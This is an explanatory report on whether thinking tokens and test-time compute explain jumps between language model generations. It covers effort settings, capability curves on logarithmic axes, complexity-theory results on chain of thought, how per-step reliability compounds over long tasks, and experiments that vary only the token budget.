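# Do thinking tokens and test-time compute explain the jumps between language model generations?

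## How models spend compute on an answer, and what counts as a qualitative gain

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Since late 2024, the leading models have written long stretches of intermediate reasoning before answering, and users can now adjust the amount. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses to perform a task.

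Each generation of models tends to score well above the one before, and some observers describe the newer models as different in kind. A more modest explanation is that newer models mostly write more reasoning and make more attempts before they answer, so the difference is one of quantity. People who argue about this often have different claims in mind, and separating those claims requires some understanding of how a model produces an answer and how to read charts that plot its score against the compute it used.

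### Writing one token at a time

A token is the unit of text that models read and write, roughly a short word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, describes this as feeding output tokens back into the model. The process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or reaches a limit.

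The numbers inside the model, its parameters, stay fixed throughout. Each new token also takes about the same amount of computation, rising somewhat as the text grows. A model that answers a hard multiplication with a single token has therefore done about as much work on it as on the word "the". The ordinary way to get more work out of the same model is to have it write more tokens, because any intermediate result it writes down becomes part of the text it reads at the next step. This intermediate writing is the chain of thought, and its tokens go by the name of thinking tokens or reasoning tokens. (Some experimental designs repeat internal layers instead and so compute longer without writing more.)

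### What pretraining and reinforcement learning each do

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. It adjusts the model's parameters to better predict each next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which encodes a great deal about language, facts and code but mainly continues whatever text it receives.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards successful outputs. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains the version that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published with its model R1. The model attempted problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics (with a symbolic calculator) or code (with a compiler and tests). A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one earned 0. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, not on the reasoning. The model still learned to write out intermediate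 explanations, go back on a failed approach and correct its own errors.

According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), the answers of R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, became both longer and more accurate during RL. The debate is difficult mainly because RL can make each token more useful and also make the model write many more of them, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the two effects.

Chains of thought are older than this kind of training. By 2022 researchers had found that prompting a model to show its steps improved its answers to arithmetic and logic questions. The shift from prompting to training came with o1, which OpenAI released in an early version on 12 September 2024. The company reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that large-scale RL had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that its accuracy rose smoothly with both more RL and more time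 spent thinking. DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later, with a published recipe. Models trained this way are now called "reasoning models", though Raschka warns against taking the name literally, since it means a model that writes an intermediate trace before its answer. By July 2026 he was describing such models as a standard part of new releases.

### Ways of spending more on one task

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to let one chain of thought run longer. This is serial compute, since each step builds on the last. It suits problems that can be solved by gradual refinement, but an early mistake can carry through everything after it, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documents. One study it reviews found that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

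A single run can also include actions. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the result comes back as text for the model to read. The software that manages this is called the scaffold, or the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). It builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task, and loops the model through reasoning, acting and observing without a person stepping in. Tool use takes tokens like any other writing, but it can also supply information that more thinking cannot. A search can find a missing fact, and running a program can show that it crashes. So when a model with tools beats a model without them, some of the gain may come from the tools and not from the extra tokens.

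The other way to use more compute is in parallel, by running the model several times on the same task and choosing among the results. The runs differ because the model selects tokens partly at random. If the answers are easy to compare, the most common one can be chosen by vote. The Stanford slides give the example of Minerva, an early mathematics model from Google, whose score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with voting. The gain levelled off before 100 samples. Voting fails when the runs share the same error, because extra votes then only make the wrong answer look more certain.

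Where a program or a second model can judge the answers, the system can pick the best one instead. Researchers use pass@k to measure the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, but a high pass@k is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt that is. For example, OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra training in programming on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points by generating many candidate programs and selecting among them with tests and a learned scoring function. Choosing submissions at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection, above the gold medal threshold.

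Systems can combine these methods, for instance by assigning different roles to several copies of a model and giving each copy the others' output. Iteration means any repeated work on one task, including further attempts, tool calls, checks and corrections.

### Effort settings in 2026

Developers of current models let users control much of this with a single setting. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of its documentation for programmers, lists five levels for most recent Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting affects the chain of thought, the tool calls and the text of the reply. Anthropic describes it as a signal to the model rather than a strict token budget, so a model on "low" still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher level. A separate limit caps the total number of tokens. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that "high" gives most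 of the gain in capability, and that "max" costs more than "xhigh", often for only a small improvement.

OpenAI offers a similar scale from "none" to "max", though each model supports only part of it. API users never see the reasoning tokens, but they pay for them at the same rate as visible output. A model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. A separate "pro" mode does more model work per answer, and users pay for the total. Some products also add parallel workers. Raschka describes an "Ultra" setting for GPT-5.6 that runs four subagents, and he expects it to score about the same as "max" but finish sooner.

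According to Google's *Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 models accepted a thinking budget in tokens, up to 32,768 for the Pro version, while Gemini 3 models take a named level, from "minimal" to "high".

Labels for thinking levels are convenient for users, but they complicate comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to "high" and Claude Opus 5.5 to "medium", so a test that uses the default settings runs them at different levels. Setting both to the same level does not fully solve this, because the same label can mean different amounts of thinking in different models, as Anthropic says of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor. Several recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also do not allow thinking to be switched off, which removes the most obvious baseline. A careful comparison therefore has to count the tokens each model used.

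### Reading a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

Results about test-time compute usually appear as a capability curve, which plots a model's score against the compute it may use. The compute axis is nearly always logarithmic, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. The philosopher Toby Ord explained how this can mislead in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, even though the line looks like steady progress.

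Take two invented models that both improve by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens.

| Tokens per task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 64% |

When tokens are plotted on a logarithmic axis, the two models' scores form parallel straight lines. The older model needs 90,000 extra tokens to go from 40% to 50%, and another 900,000 to go from 50% to 60%. The newer model leads by only 4 points, but the older model needs about 2.5 times as many tokens (10^0.4) to match it.

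Real curves cannot stay straight, because no score exceeds 100%. They usually form a stretched S, with a nearly straight middle and a flat top that may be well below 100%. Ord's Forethought essay distinguishes three ways a new model can improve on such a curve. The whole curve can shift left, so the model reaches the same scores with a fraction of the compute. It can become steeper, so that multiplying compute by a given factor raises the score more, or it can level off at a higher score. Ord considers a left shift useful but unremarkable, and a steeper slope or a higher plateau much better progress. The straight middle by itself is weak evidence of clever reasoning, since plain repeated sampling, with a checker to pick out correct answers, produces the same shape.

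Ord's main example is OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The o1 models had reached at most 32%. Three months later o3 scored between 76% and 88%, which many people took as a leap, but it also used far more compute. Compared with o1 in its low-compute setting, o3 used more than 10 times as much compute in its own low setting and more than 1,000 times as much in its high setting, at about $3,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on this benchmark. No published result compared the two models at the same cost. When Ord interpolated between the available results, o3 seemed to do better for its cost too, but he thought the data too sparse to be sure. He estimated that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of about 4 each year, which would make a thousandfold cost gap equal to roughly five years of ordinary progress. Ord notes that this estimate rests on past trends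 in training efficiency, which may not carry over to test-time compute.

### Three statements that debates run together

The claim that new models "just think more" can mean at least three things, numbered below. Every later section uses the same numbering.

1. A given model does better with more tokens.
2. Most of the score gap between two models comes from the newer one using more tokens.
3. The older model would match the newer one if given enough tokens.

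Statement 1 is about a single model, and it is clearly true of reasoning models over some range of budgets. It implies neither statement 2 nor statement 3. Suppose people normally run the older model in the table with 10,000 tokens and the newer one with 100,000. They see scores of 40% and 54%, a gap of 14 points. At 100,000 tokens the older model would score 50%, so 10 of the 14 points come from the larger budget and statement 2 holds. Statement 3 also holds, because the older model reaches 54% at about 250,000 tokens.

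Suppose that the older model's curve levels off at 52%. Statement 2 is still true, because the comparison at 100,000 tokens has not changed, but statement 3 is now false, because no budget takes the older model to 54%. Suppose instead that the curves are the original straight lines, but people had run both models with 100,000 tokens from the start. The observed gap would be 4 points and none of it would come from extra tokens, so statement 2 would be false. Statement 3 would be true, because the older model could still catch up at 250,000 tokens.

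OpenAI's latest release suggests that statement 1 can be true in practice while statement 2 is false. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If that holds for a given task, extra tokens cannot explain the gain on it, even though both generations improve when they think longer. Anthropic similarly tells developers that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often beats earlier models at "xhigh". This is weaker evidence against statement 2, because a lower effort setting does not guarantee fewer tokens.

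Statement 3 is the hardest to test, partly because "given enough tokens" doesn't specify how the older model uses them. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, solved 9% of the problems with one attempt each and 13% with a vote among 64 attempts. o1 solved 74% with one attempt each. Voting alone was clearly not going to close that gap, but these results don't show what GPT-4o might have done with a good checker and thousands of attempts, or with a scaffold that made it revise its work.

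Older models may also be unable to use a large budget. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, separates gains up to the largest amount of compute per task that a model used in training from gains beyond that amount, which he calls compute extrapolation. He considers compute extrapolation more recent and thinks AI companies are still learning to produce it. If he is right, an older model's curve may flatten at budgets where a newer model's is still rising, which would make statement 3 false for the hardest tasks.

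### Three meanings of "qualitative"

Neuron Makers' *Teaching Machines to Think* quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, calling o3's December 2024 result on it "a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". Ord saw the same result as mostly a product of higher spending. The two views need not conflict, because "qualitative" has several meanings.

A qualitative gain can mean a sudden rise in score, where one generation fails nearly all of a set of tasks and the next passes most of them. Statements 1 and 2 are relevant to this meaning. If scores climb smoothly with tokens and the newer model uses many more of them, the apparent jump is a large move along a gradual trend. How sudden a rise is also depends on how it is measured. Many evaluators now report a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%. Task length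 is measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. This number can grow steadily from year to year while models go fairly abruptly from mostly failing at a particular task to mostly succeeding.

A stricter meaning of qualitative gain is success on tasks where the older model fails at every affordable budget. The relevant test is statement 3 with a price limit. If an older model could match its successor only at a cost of a million dollars per question, it could do so in principle, but for nearly every practical purpose the newer model can do something new. More computation becomes affordable as prices fall, so a gain that is qualitative in this sense today may not be in a few years.

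A qualitative gain can also mean a change in how a model works. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through RL to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first was failing. A model that does this works differently from one that writes a single straight derivation, even if the second could reach the same score through many repeated attempts. The three statements are all about scores and budgets, so none of them settles whether such a change has happened. The evidence has to come from what models write and do while working on an answer. A new way of working may also be the reason a model can use extra tokens productively at all.

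### Why the answer matters

A company pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over every later use, but test-time costs recur with each task. If the newest abilities come mostly from large token budgets, they will at first reach only the people and problems that justify the expense, and running more copies of the model will not lower the cost per task. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* presents this as somewhat reassuring because, at o3's price of about $3,000 per task, a developer is less likely to finish training a powerful model and immediately deploy it everywhere at low cost. That reassurance weakens as the price falls, and Ord estimates that it falls fourfold each year. Gains from better training, by contrast, are available at small budgets from the first day.

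The answer also affects how far to trust safety tests. Developers and governments test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. A test with a low token budget (the most tokens a model may use on one task) can miss an ability that appears at a higher budget, and a well-funded attacker may use that higher budget. Tillman expects compute extrapolation to make such tests much harder, because a model may then perform best at budgets that its developer never used in training and that evaluators cannot afford to try. If statement 3 is true of dangerous tasks, the concern extends to models already released, whose abilities would grow with their users' budgets.

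## Theory: what extra steps make computable, and why steady gains can look sudden

Whether an older model could match its successor with enough tokens depends partly on what extra tokens can do. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry problems require, offers a partial answer. Some problems can't be solved by a language model that must answer immediately, but can be solved by the same kind of model if it writes intermediate steps first. Separately, simple probability implies that a slight gain in reliability at each step can take a model from almost always failing a long task to usually completing it.

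### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at once, using information from other positions. The designers fix the number of layers, so a text ten times as long gives the model ten times as many positions to work on in parallel, but no more stages at which one calculation can build on another.

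Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each take in bits and output one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is roughly the number of operations that must happen one after another. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. They can take a majority vote or add up a long list of numbers, because neither task needs a long chain of dependent operations.

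*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, places essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. The proofs idealise the model somewhat, usually by letting the precision of its internal numbers grow with the logarithm of the input length, but the idealised models are still fairly close to real ones. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), a TC0 circuit can approximate the output of any transformer with a fixed number of layers and standard attention to within an exponentially small error.

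### What written steps add

The model runs all its layers again for each new token, so a chain of thought lets the number of dependent operations it performs in sequence grow with the number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much computational power this adds for different numbers of steps on an input of length n.

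| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with very little memory (the class L), fairly close to TC0 |
| About n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that a computer program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Sorting a list and finding the shortest route on a map are both in P. The proof that a transformer with written steps can solve every problem in P works by making it imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one move of the machine. To work out the next move, the transformer looks back for whatever the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape,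 which is a shallow calculation. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer once per token in polynomial time, so a chain of polynomial length cannot solve anything outside P.

Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets a transformer of fixed depth perform tasks such as evaluating long arithmetic expressions. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits, showing that a transformer can evaluate a deep circuit by writing down the output of one gate after another. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) attributes the gain to the extra sequential steps, which looped transformers can also obtain by repeating their layers internally.

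A longer chain of thought can let a model solve problems that more short attempts would not. Suppose a model answers in one pass and a program takes a majority vote among many such answers. A majority vote is a threshold gate, so the combined system is still a wide, shallow circuit. *Let Me Think!* argues that one long chain of thought can match exponentially many short ones, using the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. A model with a long chain can follow the links one at a time. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model that answers in one pass cannot solve this problem in general.

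### Rearranging five objects

The standard example of a task that seems to need written steps is keeping track of the order of five objects. Given the row A B C D E and a list of n instructions for rearranging it, the problem is to find the final row. For example, the first instruction might swap positions 1 and 2, which gives B A C D E. The second might move the last object to the front, giving E B A C D, and the third might swap positions 3 and 5, giving E B D C A.

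A model that can write as it works can solve the task easily by writing the new row after each instruction. Each update depends only on the latest row and the next instruction, so a list of n instructions takes n short updates. Li and colleagues used partial results like these as the chain of thought for the task.

A model that must answer in one pass has to work in parallel. Any two neighbouring instructions combine into a single rearrangement, so the model could merge 1,024 instructions into 512, then 256, and reach one rearrangement after 10 rounds. Each doubling of the list adds a round. The class NC1 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows this way, with the logarithm of the input length, and whose gates each take only a few inputs. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers uses this method, a long enough list will need more rounds than its layers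 can perform.

Some tasks of this type have a shortcut. If every instruction flips a switch, you can find its final position without tracking each flip, by checking whether the total number is odd. A TC0 circuit can do that. Similar counting tricks work for rearrangements of up to four objects but fail for five. The reason, cited in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), is that composing permutations of five items is complete for NC1, as the computer scientist David Barrington proved in 1989. Any problem in NC1 can therefore be recast as a list of such rearrangements, so a TC0 shortcut for five objects would work for all of NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

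### Whether TC0 and NC1 really differ

Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) describes the separation as a fundamental open problem, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still has to assume it.

The status of such questions can now change within weeks, because AI systems are settling many of them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's list of OpenAI's October results, has 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns TC0 and NC1. On 24 November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that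 the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

Experts disagree about how soon that might change. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote the next day that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Responding to the new interest in the problem, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1. Wide agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it once seemed. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, was 2. OpenAI has since proved that it is 9/4.

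The general claim that written steps add power does not depend on the conjecture. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that for any reasonable step budget r(n) at least as large as the input, transformers with about r(n)^1.01 steps can solve some problem that no transformer can solve with about r(n) steps. The same holds for any exponent above 1. Their proof rests on the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which established that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. A transformer that writes n steps can do anything that one without steps can do, so some problem is solvable with about n^1.01 steps and unsolvable without steps, whether or not TC0 equals NC1. The conjecture matters for showing that particular tasks, such as rearranging five objects, need the steps.

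### From what is computable to what models do

These theorems describe how the resources a model needs grow as inputs get longer. They ignore constant factors, so doubling a budget from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens does not move a model into a new complexity class. They also do not rule out success on the inputs people actually supply. For example, merging a million rearrangements in pairs takes only 20 rounds, and large models typically have dozens of layers. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* warns that the asymptotic bound does not establish why a model makes errors on finite test inputs.

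The theorems also concern the transformer design rather than any one trained model. GPT-4o and o1 both belong to a family of models that can solve every problem in P given enough steps. Complexity theory can therefore explain why a model that writes a chain of thought might differ in kind from one that answers at once, but it does not distinguish between two generations of reasoning models. It also does not establish statement 3 for a particular older model, because that model's parameters may not implement any useful procedure for long chains.

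Training often fails to find such a procedure. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories' predictions about what transformers can do in a single pass with the behaviour of small trained transformers and pretrained language models. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. An "easy" prediction often rests on a theorist's hand-built solution, which training may never reach. For example, parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, is well within TC0, yet the trained transformers could not fit even their training data. Some "hard" predictions also failed. Theories in which each part of the model can attend to only one position at a time imply that transformers cannot take a majority vote over a long input, but the trained models learned to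 do so.

Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that their results do not imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. In 2023, a year before o1, they suggested that reinforcement learning might help. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* later supported that idea with a proof, but only for the setting it studies and only if the training data are suitable.

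A recent paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, introduced StateBench, which asks for the final values of several variables after a long series of updates. In the easiest tasks each variable keeps its initial value, and in the next tier it may be set to a new constant. Harder tasks add to a variable's current value, and the hardest swap variables with each other, much like the five objects. Small transformers trained directly on the benchmark learned the two easiest tiers at the lengths used in training, but they never fully learned the swapping tasks even at those lengths, which is what the theory would suggest.

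The same study tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the two easier tiers but scored no better than chance on the two harder ones at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The TC0 limit cannot explain these failures if the models write out their work, since one short update per assignment would solve every problem. A model may not use this method, or may use it and make a mistake somewhere in the thousands of updates.

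### How reliability compounds over a long task

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 gives the length of task it completes half the time, n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). When errors are rare, this is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

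| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | practically 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 95% |

On a benchmark of 500-step tasks, the model with 99% per-step reliability would fail almost every task and the model with 99.9% would pass most of them, even though their scores on a benchmark of single steps would differ by less than one percentage point. So a sudden rise in scores can come from steady improvement in a skill that both models have.

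Extra tokens can also raise p. If a model with 99% reliability checks its work and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective reliability is 99.9%, and it can complete tasks ten times as long. Checking uses more tokens, but perhaps only two or three times as many, which is small compared with a tenfold gain in length. The gain depends on both a new way of working (noticing and repairing mistakes) and a larger token budget, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

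### How repeated attempts compound

The arithmetic of repeated attempts is similar. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts and a reliable checker recognises a correct answer. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, an idealised version of pass@k, is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 51% after 14 attempts and 99% after 90. A model that looks nearly useless with one attempt can therefore look dependable with a hundred, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

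However, repeating a whole task until it succeeds becomes impractical when the task is long. At 99% reliability per step, a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, so each success takes about 23 million steps on average. A model with 99.9% reliability per step succeeds on 37% of attempts and needs fewer than 3,000 steps per success on average. If statement 3 means "enough whole attempts", it is true of the weaker model only if that model takes more than 8,000 times as many steps as the stronger one.

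The weaker model needs far fewer steps when a checker can inspect partial work. If the checker can verify each block of 100 steps, the model repeats only the blocks that fail. Each block succeeds 37% of the time, so it takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 2,700 steps. That matches the stronger model's total without any improvement in the weaker model itself. Software tests and proof checkers can sometimes check partial work in this way, but the first tenth of a legal argument or a research plan is often hard to verify before the rest exists.

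### When errors are not independent

In practice, a model's repeated attempts at a problem share causes of failure. For example, a model may average 5% success because it solves half of the problems in 10% of attempts and never solves the other half, which require an idea it lacks. After 14 attempts at each problem, it would have solved 39% of all the problems, and after 90 attempts 50%. Its capability curve stays flat from there, and statement 3 is false if its successor solves more than half of the problems.

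Correlation has the opposite effect on long tasks. Suppose that half of a model's runs have 99.9% reliability per step and the other half have 98.1%. The average is 99%, which would give a 0.7% success rate on 500 steps if steps succeeded independently. The actual rate would be 30%, with nearly all the successes coming from the more reliable runs. Calculating a task's success rate from average reliability can therefore badly underestimate it.

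Undetected errors limit what selection can achieve. Suppose the model is right in 5% of attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Only 51% of the accepted answers are correct, because the model produces far more wrong answers than correct ones. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they do not raise that 51%.

### Two tests of the step model

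Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made the same calculation of task length from step reliability and then tested its assumptions. To measure execution apart from knowledge and planning, they gave models everything the task required. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. Each turn, it got one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even where smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn. This fits the compounding argument, because a difference too small to see on one turn becomes large over hundreds.

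The assumption of constant reliability failed, however, because accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models, including larger ones, made more errors when they could see more errors in their own past work. Reasoning models that thought before each turn largely avoided this problem, and thinking also let models carry out far more steps within a single turn. Thinking tokens therefore did more than add attempts in this experiment, and a formula with a fixed p would miss the benefit of keeping one error from leading to others.

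*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how success falls as problems grow. It tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models to imitate R1. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets match, find the parity of a string of bits, and pick out the item at a given place in a list. List lengths ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 random problems for each length and task.

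Success fell roughly exponentially with length. On addition, the decay length, meaning the increase in length that cuts the success rate (measured above any floor) to about 37% of its value, grew from 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. If the decline came entirely from independent slips, with at most one per added number, the error rate would be about 3.7% per number for the smallest model and 0.27% for the largest. The decay length grew more slowly than model size, increasing by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling of parameters. By the compounding argument, a user with a fixed task of adding 100 numbers would still see success go from rare to usual between the smallest model and the largest.

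This test supports the step model only weakly. Laber and colleagues assumed an exponential decline and found that it fit the data well. They compared versions that differed in where the curve levels off, but a good fit does not prove that independent slips cause the decline. They also stopped each answer after 75,000 tokens and counted unfinished reasoning as wrong, so some failures may reflect the limit. The steps in the formula also cannot simply be tokens. When the task was to pick an item from a list, doubling the list made correct answers only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long, so a constant error rate per token would produce a slower-than-exponential decline as the list grew.

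Larger models also did not reach their correct answers with fewer tokens. The relation between problem length and answer length was about the same at every model size, with slight and inconsistent exceptions. Laber and colleagues describe this as no gain in efficiency, but they define efficiency only by the length of correct answers. Because the larger models were right more often, they could still need fewer tokens per correct answer if failed attempts are counted. The result is evidence against statement 2 for this family, since the larger models improved mainly by getting more answers right with chains of similar length. However, it comes from simple tasks and compares models of different sizes, not successive generations. The underlying Qwen and Llama models also differ in more than size.

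### The earlier dispute over "emergent" abilities

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had a similar argument about the effects of making models larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples, including some arithmetic tasks on which models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

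Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed most of these jumps to how researchers scored the answers. If an answer has five digits and only an exact match counts, the score is roughly p^5, where p is the chance of getting each digit right, and it stays near zero until p is fairly high. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly and predictably with model size. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models were sometimes right, but too rarely for earlier, smaller tests to detect. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade.

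Wei replied that people often want exact answers, so a jump in exact-match scores may be the jump that matters. Both sides can be right, because the smooth measure is better for forecasting, while the sharp one may better describe when a model becomes useful. Similarly, in the 500-step task, per-step reliability rises gradually, but a customer sees only whether the job is done.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in pretraining instead of by size. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, and then improved. The pattern remained under a continuous score that gave partial credit for putting more probability on the right answer. This weakens the claim that emergence is only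 an artefact of the scoring method, but it doesn't establish that any skill appeared suddenly. If a question requires several skills at once, a model may improve steadily at each without putting more probability on the right answer until it can combine them. Even a continuous score for the final answer would miss that earlier progress, so detecting it would require testing the skills separately.

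## Experiments that change only the token budget

Statement 1, that a given model does better with more tokens, is the easiest of the three to test. A researcher gives one trained model the same tasks and prompts each time and varies only how much it may think. Any change in score must come from the extra thinking or from chance. Most of these experiments support the statement, but the effect ranges from very large to negative, depending on the model and the task.

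### The first curves: o1 and o3

OpenAI based its claim that o1 improved with more RL and more thinking on two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME. In both charts, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. ARC Prize concluded in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that such a model has no single score, only a score at a given amount of compute. Outsiders could not measure how accuracy changed with thinking compute, because OpenAI released the model with that compute setting fixed.

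With an earlier and much cruder method, accuracy also rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. One entrant on ARC Prize's public leaderboard had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and used a checker to test each program on the puzzle's worked examples. This scored 43%, while the early version of o1, answering normally, scored 21% on the public puzzles. So an older model with thousands of attempts and an automatic checker could beat a newer one without them. But ARC Prize estimated that beating the whole benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

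The o3 scores that Ord discussed came from two runs of a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. The 88% run used on the order of a hundred times as much compute as the 76% run, so each tenfold increase added about 6 percentage points. The dollar figures are a poorer guide to the difference in compute. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* lists the 76% run at $200 per puzzle, a fifteenth of the $3,000 usually given for the 88% run, so the two figures evidently rest on different price estimates. OpenAI had the testers set a number of parallel samples as well as an effort level, so they could vary more than chain length.

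The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 60.8% at its high setting, for $0.50 per puzzle. OpenAI also sold o3-pro, which uses more compute on each answer. It cost about eight times as much per puzzle and scored 59.3%, so the additional spending did not improve the score on this benchmark.

### Budget forcing

Because o1's developers had not published their method, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to build a model whose thinking they could lengthen at will. In *s1*, they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with no training in long reasoning, to imitate 1,000 worked solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They then controlled the length of the model's chain of thought with a technique they called budget forcing.

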